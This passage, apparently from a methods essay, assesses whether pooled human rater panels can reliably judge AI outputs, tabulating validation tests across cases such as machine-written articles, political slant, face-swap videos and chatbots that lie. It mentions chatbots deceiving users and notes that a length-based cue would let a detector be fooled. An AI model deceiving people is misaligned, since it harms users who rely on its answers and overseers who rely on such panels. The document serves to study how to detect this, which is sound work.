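A program that flagged every long reply would have been right on 90% of the original 400 replies, slightly more often than the hundred raters. The panel's verdicts would remain useful while this chatbot's lies were longer than its honest replies. But the panel would wrongly flag the replies of a chatbot that explained the refund rules honestly and at length.

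### The cases against the tests

The next table compares the main cases on these tests. A dash means the experiments discussed here include no such test. Shuffled labels have no column because they serve the same purpose as an ordinary comparison with chance.

| Case | Did pooling work? | Clean baseline | Matched plants | Surface features | Edited cue | New systems or topics | Rater groups | Unrelated question |
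|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written profiles, ordinary readers | barely, by estimate | failed | – | failed | failed | – | – | – |
| Machine-written articles, five experts | yes | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | – | – |
| Lying chatbots in a detective game | not measured | – | – | – | – | mixed | – | – |
| Persuasive answers to reading questions | not measured | failed | – | – | – | failed | – | – |
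| Political slant | yes | passed | passed | – | – | – | passed | failed |
| Arena votes as a measure of quality | unknown | – | – | mixed | – | mixed | – | – |
| Deception labels without an answer key | unknown | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Face-swap videos | yes | passed | passed | mixed | passed | passed | – | – |
| Videos with altered sound or picture | no | passed | – | – | – | mixed | – | – |

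Some of these marks are generous. The experts' articles matched only in topic and approximate length, and all came from journalism. Slant failed the last test because people's ratings of bias and fairness were very close to their ratings of approval.

Panel size doesn't explain which cases worked. Five experts made one mistake on 300 articles, while about a thousand visitors per video misjudged a fifth of the face swaps. Pooling worked on articles and face swaps because most raters were right about most of the outputs. For slant, the researchers wanted to measure the raters' perceptions themselves. Pooling did poorly on the profiles because readers relied on the same misleading cues, and on the altered videos because the typical fake drew too few votes or the same fakes fooled most people.

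In the successful cases, the researchers also used outputs with known properties to set up or interpret the ratings. Russell and colleagues used known articles to choose their experts, Postiglione and colleagues used known videos to weight their raters, and Stray and colleagues used deliberately one-sided answers to judge the size of a slant. The volunteers who labeled deception had no such reference. An easy first step would be to establish a baseline: the same people could label replies that a researcher had already checked and found to be honest.
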